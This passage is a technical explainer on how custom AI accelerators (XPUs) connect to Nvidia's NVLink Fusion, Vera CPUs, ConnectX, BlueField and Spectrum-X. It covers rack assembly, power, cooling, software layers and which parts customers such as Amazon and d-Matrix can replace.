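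An XPU on PCIe also loses part of the coherence. It can read current values in Vera's memory, but it can't cache them and rely on the hardware to invalidate the copies when the originals change. Programmers have to copy data explicitly or add steps that discard old copies. Vera supports CXL 3.1, a protocol that adds coherence to PCIe wiring, so a customer could in principle keep full coherence at PCIe speed. Nvidia's slides do not show an XPU connected that way.

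Nvidia's *NVLink-C2C* page claims up to six times the energy efficiency of the PCIe Gen 6 circuits on Nvidia's chips, and 3.5 times the area efficiency. If PCIe used 6 picojoules per bit and C2C used 1, moving 450 gigabytes per second would take about 22 watts over PCIe and 4 over C2C. The 18-watt saving would be under 1 per cent of the power of a 2,000-watt XPU, so bandwidth and coherence are better reasons to choose C2C. Nvidia's figure is also for advanced packaging, and two chips on an ordinary circuit board may save less. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia opens up NVLink for chiplets to take on PCI Express* reported an older claim of 25 times the energy efficiency of PCIe Gen 5.

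The difference would hardly affect an XPU that keeps all its data in HBM. NVLink would still connect it to the other XPUs at full speed, since that traffic doesn't pass through the CPU.

### Who builds the C2C connection into the XPU?

An XPU needs matching circuits to use C2C, and Nvidia's descriptions of them differ. In May 2025, Nvidia senior director Dion Harris said the chiplet for custom accelerators would connect to the NVLink switch and, through C2C, to Nvidia's Grace CPU. He said Nvidia had taped out the chiplet, meaning it had finished the design for manufacture, according to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025).

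Three months later, Nvidia's slides listed the NVLink chiplet and "NVLink C2C IP Integration" as separate items. IP here means a circuit design that one company licenses to another for use in its chips. If the slides describe the current plan, Marvell or another design company would have to build Nvidia's C2C circuits into the XPU package, work that Nvidia would have done in its chiplet under the plan Harris described. The change would give Marvell more layout and testing work on each XPU.

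### How ConnectX moves data without the CPU

ConnectX cards send data between racks by remote direct memory access (RDMA). With conventional networking, the operating system copies a program's data into its own memory, divides it into packets and passes them to the network card. The receiving computer does the same in reverse. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this work would occupy many CPU cores. With RDMA, the cards do it themselves. To send data from XPU A to XPU B in another rack:

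1. The software for B registers an area of B's memory with B's card and receives a key. It sends the address and the key to A.
2. The software for A puts a request in its card's queue, giving the location of the data, the destination address and the key.
3. A's card reads the data from A's memory over PCIe, divides it into packets and sends them.
4. B's card checks the key and writes the data straight into B's memory.
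5. B's card confirms that the data have arrived, and A's card reports that the request is complete.

The CPUs help set up the transfer but don't touch the data. RDMA began on InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers. A version called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) puts the same messages into Ethernet packets. ConnectX-9, the current card, supports both InfiniBand and RoCE.

The card can read an XPU's memory directly only if the XPU's driver gives it the data's location and permits the access. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 manual lists GPUDirect RDMA, which provides this direct access for Nvidia's GPUs, and PeerDirect, which removes unneeded copies between PCIe devices, but it gives no instructions for a custom XPU. Without this driver support, data would have to pass through Vera's memory when sent and again when received.

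Each RDMA transfer requires a request to the network card and a notice when the transfer finishes, so RDMA suits large blocks of data better than the small, scattered reads that NVLink handles well.

### Is ConnectX-9's speed per card or per accelerator?

Nvidia quotes both 800 and 1,600 gigabits per second for ConnectX-9. One card carries up to 800, according to the manual, while each GPU in the Vera Rubin rack gets 1,600 from two ConnectX-9 chips. For every four GPUs, Aubrey counts four boards and Nvidia counts eight SuperNICs, its name for network cards tuned for AI. The counts agree if each board has two chips.

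Nvidia's totals for the rack need some care too. In its June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia listed 0.8 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth for each pair of GPUs, or 0.4 per GPU. That is 1,600 gigabits per second (0.2 terabytes) in each direction. The current product page from Nvidia lists 0.45 per GPU, although the cards have not changed. The extra is probably BlueField. One BlueField-4 serves four GPUs and carries 0.2 terabytes per second in both directions together:

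- four GPUs × 0.4 TB/s = 1.6 TB/s through ConnectX,
- adding BlueField gives 1.8 TB/s,
- 1.8 ÷ 4 = 0.45 TB/s per GPU.

The same sum gives the page's total of 32.4 terabytes per second for the rack. Traffic between accelerators in different racks normally uses ConnectX, so the figure for that traffic is 0.2 terabytes per second each way.

A custom XPU reaches that rate only if it has enough PCIe lanes. Sixteen Gen 6 lanes carry 128 gigabytes per second each way, more than the 100 that one card needs. Two cards need 32 lanes. Sixteen Gen 5 lanes carry only 64 gigabytes per second, so a card would need a second set of lanes to run at full speed. Nvidia sells an extension card for this.

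### How long does it take to move 10 gigabytes?

| Path | One-way rate | Time for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to another XPU in the rack | 1,500 GB/s | 6.7 ms |
| NVLink-C2C, half of one Vera's bandwidth | 450 GB/s | 22 ms |
| Two ConnectX-9 cards, to another rack | 200 GB/s | 50 ms |
| One ConnectX-9 card, to another rack | 100 GB/s | 100 ms |

NVLink is 7.5 times as fast as the two network cards together. Dividing Nvidia's headline figures incorrectly gives 15 because Nvidia counts both directions for NVLink but only one for the cards. The transfer times also assume that both links run at their full specified speed. If NVLink reached 92 per cent of its specification, as it did in tests of the previous rack, and the network reached 95 per cent, the transfers would take 7.2 and 53 milliseconds respectively.

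The NVLink rate in the table comes from Nvidia's current product page, which lists 3 terabytes per second per GPU and 216 terabytes per second for the rack. The June datasheet listed 3.6 per GPU, so the 3 in Nvidia's later post about d-Matrix looks like part of a general revision rather than rounding. At the old rate, transferring 10 gigabytes would take 5.6 milliseconds, and NVLink would be nine times as fast as the cards.

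Some jobs can tolerate the slower path. Nvidia says d-Matrix's XPU racks can work with Nvidia's GPU racks on disaggregated inference, in which different machines handle different stages of a request. For example, GPUs might process a long prompt and XPUs generate the answer. The GPUs would send the stored conversation to the XPUs only once. Sending a 33-gigabyte conversation takes 0.17 seconds through one accelerator's two cards, or about 0.02 seconds if eight accelerators each send an eighth. The user would barely notice the delay. Tensor parallelism between racks would slow down far more because it exchanges data at every layer.

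### What BlueField does outside the host CPU

Cloud companies often rent out whole servers, which gives the customer control of the operating system on the host CPU. The customer, or an attacker who had broken in, could switch off any security software the cloud company ran there. BlueField avoids this by running that software on a separate processor with its own memory and operating system. This also leaves the host CPU more time to feed the accelerators.

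BlueField-4 combines a 64-core version of the Grace CPU with a ConnectX-9 network chip. Aubrey lists 128 gigabytes of memory and 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, up from 32 gigabytes and 400 gigabits per second in BlueField-3. Nvidia also makes a storage version for its BlueField-4 STX racks, and describes that processor as a combination of Vera and ConnectX-9.

BlueField can make remote storage appear to be a drive inside the server. When a customer's program asks for part of a model file, BlueField checks that the customer may read the file, fetches the data from a storage machine elsewhere in the data centre, decrypts it and places it in the server's memory. The program needs no changes, and the customer never receives the passwords for the storage network. According to Aubrey, BlueField-4 can handle 20 million 4-kilobyte requests per second. That is about 80 gigabytes per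 second, or four fifths of what its network connection can carry.

BlueField separates customers on the network in a similar way. The operator gives each customer a virtual network, and BlueField checks each packet against the operator's rules before it leaves the server. Software on the host cannot change those rules.

Most of the traffic between accelerators, however, goes through ConnectX. For four accelerators, ConnectX provides 6,400 gigabits per second and BlueField 800. Nvidia's slides show the ConnectX cards on the "east-west" network between accelerators and the BlueField DPU on the "north-south" network to storage and users. The operator therefore has to control the ConnectX cards as well. Aubrey says BlueField-4's ASTRA security system lets the operator set up and isolate the equipment in a compute tray from one trusted point. That equipment presumably includes the ConnectX cards.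 ConnectX-9 can also encrypt data and keep customers' traffic separate by itself.

None of this protects a customer's data from the cloud company. Such protection requires confidential computing, in which the chips encrypt data in use and prove to the customer that they are genuine and running approved software. Nvidia advertises this for the whole Vera Rubin rack, including its Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs and NVLink connections. To join such a system, a custom XPU would need its own encryption and a way to prove its identity, and Nvidia does not describe how an XPU would provide them.

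BlueField also supports shared storage for data from old conversations. An inference system can keep data from recent conversations in HBM, move older data to Vera's memory, and send the rest to storage racks that many accelerators can reach. Nvidia claims up to five times the tokens per second and power efficiency of traditional storage, but does not name the storage system it compared against.

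The shared store is slower than Vera's memory. Fetching a 33-gigabyte conversation through one BlueField takes about a third of a second. If all four accelerators fetched different conversations at once, each would wait 1.3 seconds. Even that can be much quicker than processing 100,000 words again. An XPU's inference software would need to support the store, and Nvidia mentions only GPUs when describing it.

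### How Spectrum-X joins the racks

Spectrum-X is Nvidia's Ethernet system for AI clusters, made up of switches, ConnectX cards and software. The current switch chip, Spectrum-6, carries 102.4 terabits per second across 128 ports of 800 gigabits or 512 ports of 200 gigabits. Customers who prefer InfiniBand can buy Nvidia's Quantum switches instead.

Ordinary Ethernet handles AI traffic poorly because of how it chooses paths. Large networks have several equally good routes between any two racks. A conventional switch picks one by applying a formula to the addresses in each packet, so that all packets in a stream take the same route and arrive in order. This works well for thousands of small streams from office computers or websites, which spread out evenly, but AI clusters have a few enormous streams. If four streams choose among four routes at random, the chance that each gets its own is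 4! ÷ 4⁴ = 24 ÷ 256, or about 9 per cent. Otherwise, at least two streams share a route while another route is empty, and the whole job runs at the speed of the slowest stream.

Adaptive routing solves this by sending each packet along a route chosen by how busy the routes are. Packets from one stream then arrive out of order. With RDMA, the receiving card can write each packet to its proper address in memory and report the transfer complete only when all of them are there. The ConnectX-9 manual lists packet reordering among the card's features. The switch and the card both have to support adaptive routing, which is partly why Nvidia sells them as one system.

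Adaptive routing cannot help when many accelerators send data to the same one, because every route ends at the same port. If eight accelerators each send 100 gigabytes per second to a port that accepts 100, the excess 700 gigabytes per second queues in the switch and reaches 7 megabytes after 10 microseconds. Flow control can stop the queue from overflowing, but it can also delay unrelated data behind the blocked packets.

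Spectrum-X uses congestion control to deal with this. The switches measure their queues and report them to the sending cards, which slow down, in this example to 12.5 gigabytes per second each. Aubrey says ConnectX-9 and Spectrum-6 do this early enough to prevent congestion. Some queueing is unavoidable, since a report takes a few microseconds to reach the sender.

Nvidia also reduces the number of switches by splitting each card's 800-gigabit connection into four parts and sending each part through a separate network, or plane. In a two-layer network, half the ports on a lower switch face the cards and half face the upper switches, so 128-port switches can connect 128 × 128 ÷ 2 = 8,192 cards at 800 gigabits. With 512 ports of 200 gigabits per switch, the limit rises to 131,072 cards. Each card keeps its full bandwidth across the four planes, and the operator avoids a third layer of switches.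 Nvidia says this cuts the number of switches by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent with a three-layer network needing five switches for every three in a two-layer network of the same capacity.

### How much faster is Spectrum-X?

Nvidia has published three performance results for Spectrum-X:

- Exchanges of uneven amounts of data among many accelerators, which are typical of models with experts, finish three times as fast as on off-the-shelf Ethernet.
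- AI networking performance in general is up to 1.6 times as high.
- Network efficiency reaches up to 95 per cent in installations with more than 100,000 GPUs.

All three figures come from Nvidia, which does not identify the competing switches or explain how it configured them. The larger gain is plausible for uneven exchanges because they create the kind of congestion that Spectrum-X is designed to prevent. If the other two figures describe the same kind of test, ordinary Ethernet would reach about 95 ÷ 1.6 = 59 per cent efficiency. A well-tuned Ethernet network from another supplier may do considerably better, since adaptive routing and congestion control are not unique to Nvidia.

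The effect on a whole job is smaller. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds and the accelerators spend 30 of them waiting for the network. Making the network 1.6 times as fast cuts the wait to about 19 milliseconds and the step to about 89, a saving of 11 per cent. That is still worth a lot in a cluster that costs billions of dollars. A job that overlaps most of its communication with calculation would save less.

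Nvidia says CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, SpaceXAI and Tesla are among the first companies to use Spectrum-6. It presents the switch as part of its own Vera Rubin platform, and it has published no Spectrum-X results for a cluster of custom XPUs.

### What has Nvidia documented for custom XPUs?

Nvidia has published designs that combine all four parts with a third-party XPU, but no measurements from a working system. Its August 2025 slides are the most detailed source. The March 2026 announcement with Marvell lists only the product families, not their models, speeds or connections. In September, d-Matrix was publicly named as planning to use all four parts.

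| Part | Documented for XPUs | Only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | Slides show it as the host for two XPUs, connected by NVLink-C2C or PCIe | d-Matrix plans to use it |
| ConnectX | Slides show the cards beside the XPUs, and the manual covers their standard connections | d-Matrix plans to use ConnectX-9 |
| BlueField | Slides show a DPU on the XPU board | d-Matrix plans to use BlueField-4 |
| Spectrum-X | Slides show it as the scale-out network for XPU racks | d-Matrix plans to use it |

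Nvidia also describes a rack that customers can configure for XPUs, with Spectrum-X Ethernet wiring instead of NVLink. Nvidia doesn't name any XPU that uses this rack.

Spectrum-X and BlueField should be the easiest to combine with a custom chip. A Spectrum-X switch receives ordinary Ethernet packets, and the kind of processor that produced them does not matter. BlueField works mainly with the host CPU, and its network and storage functions depend little on the XPU. ConnectX uses standard PCIe, but direct access to the XPU's memory depends on the customer's driver. Connecting Vera through C2C takes the most new work, because the XPU must contain Nvidia's circuits and follow the same coherence rules as the CPU.

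A custom chip usually takes several years to design and manufacture, so the first Marvell-built XPUs for this system may also be paired with newer versions of these parts. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap already includes ConnectX-10 and a Spectrum-7 switch with twice the capacity of Spectrum-6.

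## How are the parts assembled into a working rack?

Suppose a cloud company wants a rack with 72 Marvell-built XPUs and buys the other parts from Nvidia and its suppliers. Neither Marvell nor Nvidia has announced such a rack. But NVLink Fusion customers use the same rack design as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia lists as in full production, so most of the part counts carry over, with an XPU in place of each GPU.

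### Boards and compute trays

Assembly starts with 36 boards, each holding two XPU packages and one Vera CPU. Marvell delivers the packages with the HBM and Nvidia's NVLink Fusion chiplet already inside. A manufacturer mounts them on the board with voltage regulators, which convert the rack's roughly 50 volts to the 1 volt or less that the chips need. A 2,000-watt XPU running at 0.8 volts draws 2,500 amperes, so the regulators must be very close to it.

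Two boards go into each compute tray, a drawer about 44 millimetres high. They plug into a midplane, a circuit board that connects them to removable bays at the front of the tray, which hold the ConnectX-9 chips and the BlueField-4. The previous generation made these connections with cables. Nvidia said in March 2026 that removing the tray's cables, hoses and fans had cut assembly time from nearly two hours to five minutes, and in July it said assembly took one minute.

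Eighteen trays with four XPUs each make 72. The full count, assuming one chiplet and eight HBM stacks per XPU, is:

| Part | Per compute tray | Per rack | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom XPU | 4 | 72 | Marvell |
| NVLink Fusion chiplet, inside the XPU package | 4 | 72 | Nvidia |
| HBM stack, inside the XPU package | 32 | 576 | Memory makers |
| Vera CPU | 2 | 36 | Nvidia |
| ConnectX-9 chip | 8 | 144 | Nvidia |
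| BlueField-4 DPU | 1 | 18 | Nvidia |
| NVLink Switch chip, in nine switch trays | – | 36 | Nvidia |
| Copper cable cartridge | – | 4 | MGX suppliers |
| Rack frame, power and cooling parts | – | 1 set | MGX suppliers |

Marvell supplies 72 of the main processors and network chips in this rack, and Nvidia supplies 234, plus the 72 chiplets inside Marvell's packages. The Spectrum-X switches are usually in separate networking racks.

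### Switch trays and the copper spine

The nine switch trays sit in the middle of the stack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. Norton (2025), in *Case Study*, gives this layout for Nvidia's Blackwell rack, and the current rack has the same number of trays. The 27 trays together are 1.2 metres high. No compute tray is more than about 0.8 metres from any switch tray, which is within the reach of plain copper.

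The spine, a set of four cable cartridges at the back of the rack, connects the trays. Nvidia says it contains 5,000 copper cables totalling more than two miles, or about 0.64 metres each on average. With one link from each XPU to each of the 36 switch chips, the rack has 2,592 links, or about two cables per link. The trays have blind-mate connectors, which align with the spine automatically when a technician slides the tray in.

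A technician can replace a switch tray while the rack is running. While the tray is out, each XPU keeps 32 of its 36 links, or 89 per cent of its NVLink bandwidth, and Nvidia's software routes traffic through the remaining switches. Replacing a compute tray is more disruptive because, as Aubrey notes, the tray has to go offline, which takes four XPUs away from whatever job they were running.

### Power and cooling

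Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current and feed it into the busbar, a thick copper bar that runs up the back of the rack. Nvidia's liquid-cooled busbars now carry up to 5,000 amperes, compared with 1,400 in the Blackwell specification. At 50 volts, 5,000 amperes deliver 250 kilowatts. The 72 XPUs would use 144 kilowatts at 2,000 watts each, leaving about 100 kilowatts for the rest of the rack. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Guide* reports 190 to 230 kilowatts for Nvidia's own rack, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

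The rack's power draw can change very quickly during training because all the accelerators calculate at the same time and then wait for data at the same time. Nvidia's rack has capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU to smooth out these swings. For 72 accelerators, that is 28,800 joules, enough to cover a 100-kilowatt change for 0.29 seconds. Nvidia's GPUs monitor how full the capacitors are and adjust their power use accordingly. A custom XPU would need its own circuits and firmware to do the same.

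Coolant enters the rack at 45 degrees Celsius and flows through narrow channels in cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips. If it warms by 10 degrees, a 2,000-watt XPU needs about 2.9 litres per minute, and a 200-kilowatt rack needs almost 290. Because the coolant can enter this warm, outdoor air is enough to cool it in many climates. Nvidia estimates that the energy saved compared with 35-degree coolant could power up to 10 per cent more racks.

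### What MGX standardises

MGX, Nvidia's modular rack and server design, sets standard dimensions and connections so that trays from different makers fit the same rack. Nvidia has contributed the Blackwell version to the Open Compute Project, through which companies share hardware designs. According to Norton, this covers the rack's width and busbar, the blind-mate connectors for cables and coolant, a common tray chassis, the removable front bays and the shapes of the compute boards. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* reported in October 2025 that Nvidia also intended to contribute its newer rack and tray designs.

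The open MGX specification doesn't cover the NVLink chips. Another company can build an MGX rack without Nvidia's involvement, but it needs Nvidia's switches and chiplets to run NVLink in it.

Nvidia has not published a list of what an XPU maker must redesign, but much of it follows from how the parts work. The rack frame, power shelves, busbar, coolant pipes and switch trays don't touch the XPU, so a customer can probably reuse them unchanged. The spine also stays the same if the XPU has the usual 36 links. The network bays should fit if the new board has matching connectors.

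The board has to change because every XPU has its own package size, pin layout and supply voltages. Engineers must reposition the voltage regulators and reroute the wiring to the CPU, the network cards and the spine. They also need a new cold plate, because one made for a GPU may not touch the XPU's HBM stacks evenly, or may send too little coolant over the XPU's hottest area. StorageReview's *NVIDIA MediaTek Partnership Deepens With $3.5 Billion Investment* lists thermal and mechanical qualification, the tests that prove such parts work reliably, among the main difficulties of putting custom accelerators in racks.

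Firmware is the third large job. Each chip needs a set order for switching on its supply voltages, limits for its temperature sensors and a response to faults. The management controller in each tray, a small computer that runs even when the main processors are off, has to be programmed with all of these.

Nvidia provides reference trays as a starting point, and its manufacturing partners handle design and integration. In Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory*, Jack Luoh of Quanta, which assembles servers, says that Vera Rubin production is approaching full automation and that XPU makers could use most of the same equipment. That would spare them much of the cost of a new production line, though they would still pay for the new board and its testing.

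### The software layers

Nvidia supplies the software for the NVLink network, and the XPU's owner has to supply the software for calculations. The most detailed description comes from Nvidia's August 2025 slides, so some names may have changed. The slides do not always identify the author of a layer, but the likely division is:

| Layer | Job | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and calculation routines | Turn a model into XPU instructions | Customer |
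| NCCL core | Plans exchanges of data between accelerators | Nvidia |
| NCCL's XPU layer | Carries out those exchanges on the XPU | Probably the customer, with Nvidia's help |
| XPU driver | Gives programs access to the chip | Customer |
| NVLink bridge library | Lets the driver control the chiplet | Nvidia |
| Chiplet firmware | Starts and monitors the NVLink links | Nvidia |
| Fabric management | Sets addresses and routes | Nvidia, with extensions for the XPU |
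| Diagnostics | Find faulty parts | Nvidia for the links and rack, customer for the XPU |

Marvell would normally add low-level software for the circuits it licenses, such as its SerDes. Customers can also hire a design company to write more of the driver.

Starting the rack would use these layers roughly in this order:

1. The management controller in each tray turns on the power and checks for leaks and overheating.
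2. The XPU's firmware starts the compute die and its memory. Nvidia's firmware starts the chiplet, which tests its links to the switches.
3. Fabric-management software on the switch trays finds the 72 XPUs, assigns each a range of addresses and sets the routes between them.
4. The XPU driver, using the bridge library, makes the other XPUs' memory available to programs.
5. NCCL examines the connections and chooses a method for each type of exchange.
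6. A program written in PyTorch, a common framework for AI models, requests an all-reduce. The NCCL core plans it, and the XPU layer turns the plan into copies, stores or requests to the switches.

The fourth step needs care because chips have different rules about when a write becomes visible to other processors. If an XPU sends some data and then a "ready" signal, the receiver must not get the signal before the data. Customers can handle these rules in their extensions to Nvidia's memory-management software.

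Nvidia's diagnostic tools test single trays in the factory and the NVLink network in the finished rack, and they record link errors while the rack is running. They help a technician distinguish a damaged cable from a bad chiplet. The customer needs its own tests to detect an XPU that returns wrong answers while its links work.

### Can an XPU run CUDA programs?

Connecting an XPU to NVLink does not by itself let it run CUDA programs. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Its compiler produces instructions for Nvidia's processing units, and an XPU has different units with their own instruction set. NVLink carries requests to read and write memory, but it does not translate programs.

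Nvidia promises access to its CUDA-X libraries for systems that combine a custom CPU with Nvidia GPUs, but makes no such promise for custom XPUs. Large customers often have their own software already. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* notes that Amazon's software stack is separate from Nvidia's, even though Amazon also buys many Nvidia GPUs.

How much work it takes to move a model to an XPU depends on how its developers wrote it. If they used only standard PyTorch operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, the XPU's compiler can supply its own version of each. If they wrote routines in CUDA to make the model faster, somebody has to rewrite those for the XPU.

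### Do XPUs and GPUs share one NVLink domain?

Buyers should plan for XPUs and GPUs to sit in separate racks and NVLink domains, as they do in every detailed configuration Nvidia has described for custom XPUs. On its product page, Nvidia describes 72 XPUs connected to each other and says an operator can mix Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with "XPU-based systems" for inference. In its post about d-Matrix, Nvidia puts the XPUs in their own domain, alongside the GPU racks.

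Some descriptions suggest closer mixing of GPUs and XPUs. In May 2025, Nvidia wrote that its NVLink chip was for "scaling up" hybrid systems of Nvidia and custom processors. Astera Labs' *Why Connectivity is the New Frontier of AI Infrastructure* goes further, saying that NVLink Fusion lets XPUs connect to Nvidia GPUs over NVLink. Astera is a partner in the programme, so it may know of plans that Nvidia has not published. Nvidia's slides also show NCCL with one layer for GPUs and another for XPUs, though this would be just as useful if each rack contained only one kind of processor.

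A domain with both GPUs and XPUs would be awkward to use, though Nvidia has not ruled it out and the switches could probably carry the traffic. In tensor parallelism, if a GPU finishes its slice of a layer in 10 microseconds and an XPU takes 15, the GPU is idle for a third of the time. Programmers could give the GPU a bigger slice, but the best split would change with the model and the number of users. The two chips would also have to use the same number formats for any totals calculated in the switches.

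Nvidia says XPU and GPU systems can use the same rack positions, cooling, power delivery and management systems. So an operator could build a data centre before its XPU is ready, fill it with GPU racks, and replace some of them with XPU racks later. This works only if the XPU racks stay within the power and cooling limits of those positions.

Nvidia's LPX racks fit the same positions. Each holds 256 LPUs in 32 trays of eight, connected directly to one another by copper cables instead of NVLink. The version of the rack with Ethernet wiring instead of NVLink holds up to 256 XPUs.

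### How disaggregated inference works

Disaggregated inference separates prefill, the stage that reads the prompt, from decode, the stage that writes the answer. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed because the chip handles the whole prompt at once, while decode depends mainly on memory speed because the chip reads the parameters again for every word.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, running on an accelerator that performs 5,000 trillion operations per second and reads 22 terabytes per second from memory. Each parameter requires about two operations per word:

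| | Arithmetic | Reading the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 4,096 words | 115 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Decode, one word for one user | 0.03 ms | 3.2 ms |

During decode, the arithmetic circuits in this example are idle about 99 per cent of the time. Serving many users together keeps them busier, because the chip reads the parameters once for the whole group. But a long prompt arriving on the same chip can delay everyone's next word by a tenth of a second. With separate racks for prompt processing and decode, the operator can avoid these delays and choose a suitable chip for each stage.

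A request to a site with both kinds of rack would go as follows:

1. Scheduling software sends the prompt to a GPU rack.
2. The GPUs process it and produce the key-value cache.
3. The network cards copy the cache to an XPU rack.
4. The XPUs generate the answer one word at a time.

Nvidia offers Dynamo for scheduling and NIXL, a data-transfer library, for copying the key-value cache. For a model like Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a 4,096-word prompt is about 1.3 gigabytes, which takes less than 7 milliseconds to send through one accelerator's two network cards. The XPU's software must be able to read the cache, so it has to convert or rearrange the data if the GPUs use a different number format or split the cache among a different number of chips.

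The prefill and decode racks each need a copy of the model, and the operator has to decide how many of each to buy. Suppose an accelerator with the speeds above writes 500-word answers for 32 users at a time. At each step it reads about 113 gigabytes, the parameters plus 32 caches, and it finishes all the answers in about 2.6 seconds, or about 80 milliseconds per answer. Reading each prompt takes 115 milliseconds, so the operator needs roughly three prefill accelerators for every two decode accelerators. If users start sending prompts twice as long, prefill becomes the bottleneck and some decode accelerators sit idle.

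StorageReview's *d-Matrix Raptor XPUs Join NVIDIA MGX Racks Through NVLink Fusion* lists AI coding assistants as an intended use, with Nvidia's GPUs processing the code and XPUs generating the reply. Nvidia also sells its LPX racks for fast replies, so an XPU designed mainly for decode, the stage that generates the reply, would compete with LPX for a place beside the GPUs.

### What changes in larger NVLink domains

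Nvidia plans domains of up to 1,152 accelerators. It has described these sizes for its future GPUs:

| Domain | Racks | Accelerators per rack | GPU generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 1 | 144 | Rubin Ultra |
| NVL576 | 8 | 72 | Rubin Ultra |
| NVL1152 | 8 | 144 | Feynman |

Nvidia's product page for NVLink Fusion also mentions domains of up to 1,152, but gives no date for when custom XPUs will be able to use them. AllMind's *d-Matrix drinks the Nvidia Kool-Aid with NVLink Fusion and MGX rack designs*, which summarises a report in The Register, says d-Matrix is aiming for 144 XPUs in one domain by the end of 2027.

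The names can be confusing because Nvidia's 2025 roadmap counted the dies inside each GPU separately. Today's 72-GPU rack appeared there as NVL144, and NVL576 meant a single rack. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks, also contains 1,152 GPUs, but in 16 separate domains of 72.

Nvidia has designed a new MGX rack, called Kyber, to hold 144 accelerators. Doubling the number of accelerators roughly doubles the power. A 400-kilowatt rack would need 8,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 500 at 800 volts, which is why MGX suppliers are developing 800-volt equipment. The trays and power parts would have to change, so a board made for today's rack would probably not fit Kyber.

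The 576- and 1,152-accelerator domains each span eight racks, which is too far for plain copper. Nvidia plans to keep copper inside each rack and connect the racks with optical links and a second layer of switches. It has built a working prototype of the 576-GPU system, called Polyphe, from GB200 hardware.

The second layer needs many more switch chips. Eight of today's racks have 288. To give 576 accelerators full bandwidth to any other rack, the first-layer chips would have to use half of their 72 ports for accelerators and half for the second layer:

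- 576 accelerators × 36 links = 20,736 links,
- first layer: 20,736 ÷ 36 = 576 chips,
- second layer: 20,736 ÷ 72 = 288 chips.

The total is 864 switch chips, three times as many as in eight separate racks. Nvidia could use fewer by providing less bandwidth between racks than inside them, or by making switch chips with more ports. It has not published the number for either large domain.

Each of those racks would have 2,592 optical links, too many for pluggable modules, which is most likely why Nvidia plans to use co-packaged optics. Marvell's optical technology would be most useful in this part of the system. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* describes the NVLink Fusion chiplet as working over photonic or electrical links. If so, the XPU could eventually have an optical connection, although Nvidia's slides show only a copper one.

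A larger domain is also more likely to contain a broken part. If each accelerator works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all are working at a given moment is 93 per cent for 72 accelerators, 56 per cent for 576 and 32 per cent for 1,152. Operators of the largest domains will therefore need spare accelerators and software that can move work to them without restarting the whole job.

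## Which parts can a customer replace, and what have adopters chosen?

A customer that wants its XPUs on NVLink has to take two parts from Nvidia, the NVLink Fusion chiplet and the NVLink Switch. It can use other suppliers for the host CPU, network cards, DPU and Ethernet switches, and it can hire a company other than Marvell to help design the XPU. Amazon plans to use its own parts almost everywhere it can, while the start-up d-Matrix plans to buy nearly the full set from Nvidia.

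### How the rules loosened

When Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion in May 2025, it showed two kinds of rack. One paired Nvidia's GPUs with a customer's CPU, and the other paired Nvidia's CPUs with a customer's XPU. A custom CPU would connect to the GPUs through NVLink-C2C. CRN reported that Nvidia's Dion Harris called the two configurations "a starting point" and said they were the only ones the company was discussing for now. Fujitsu and Qualcomm were the first companies to offer CPUs for the programme.

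In both racks, one of the two main processors came from Nvidia, so a company such as Amazon, which makes its own CPU and accelerator, could not use both. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would use NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 accelerator together with its own Graviton CPUs. Nvidia said adopters can use "as little or much of the platform as they want". According to its later documents, they can also use any NIC, DPU or scale-out switch.

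The choice of CPUs has also grown. In September 2026 Nvidia said the programme supports all major CPU architectures, meaning Arm, x86 and RISC-V, and listed Intel, Arm and the RISC-V designer SiFive as partners. The list still includes Fujitsu but not Qualcomm, though it may be incomplete. Nvidia describes these CPUs as working "alongside NVIDIA GPUs", so it is less clear whether a non-Nvidia CPU could use NVLink-C2C to share memory with a non-Nvidia XPU. A customer could still connect the two through PCIe.

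### Must every system contain an Nvidia product?

Tom's Hardware reported that every system must include at least one Nvidia product. Other outlets have repeated this rule, but its origin is hard to find. Neither CRN's account of the 2025 briefing nor Nvidia's posts about Amazon and d-Matrix include it. It may have started as a description of the two original racks, each of which had one Nvidia processor.

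The rule makes no practical difference for XPUs on NVLink, because these systems always contain Nvidia's chiplet and switch. Trainium4 would satisfy the rule by using Nvidia's switch, even though Amazon makes the CPU and the accelerator. Such a contract term would matter only for a system that used another part of the programme, such as NVLink-C2C, without an NVLink network.

The difficulty of changing each part after the first system is running matters more to a customer. Nvidia has not published a guide to this, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on how the parts connect.

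| Part | Can another company supply it? | What a later change would probably involve |
|---|---|---|
| XPU design services | Yes | New licensed circuits and a new layout |
| NVLink Fusion chiplet | No | A new XPU package, and new logic behind the UCIe port |
| NVLink Switch | No | A different scale-up network, with its own cables and software |
| Host CPU | Yes | A new board, plus changes to the XPU if it used NVLink-C2C |
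| NIC | Yes | New drivers and perhaps a new network bay |
| DPU | Yes | Moving the operator's storage and security software |
| Scale-out switch | Yes | Retuning the network, with no change to the XPU |
| MGX rack parts | Yes, from several suppliers | Little, if the new parts follow the same design |

An operator could replace a Spectrum-X switch in an afternoon, but replacing NVLink could take years because the customer would have to redesign the XPU's package and perhaps its compute die, then test and manufacture the result.

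### What Amazon and d-Matrix plan to use

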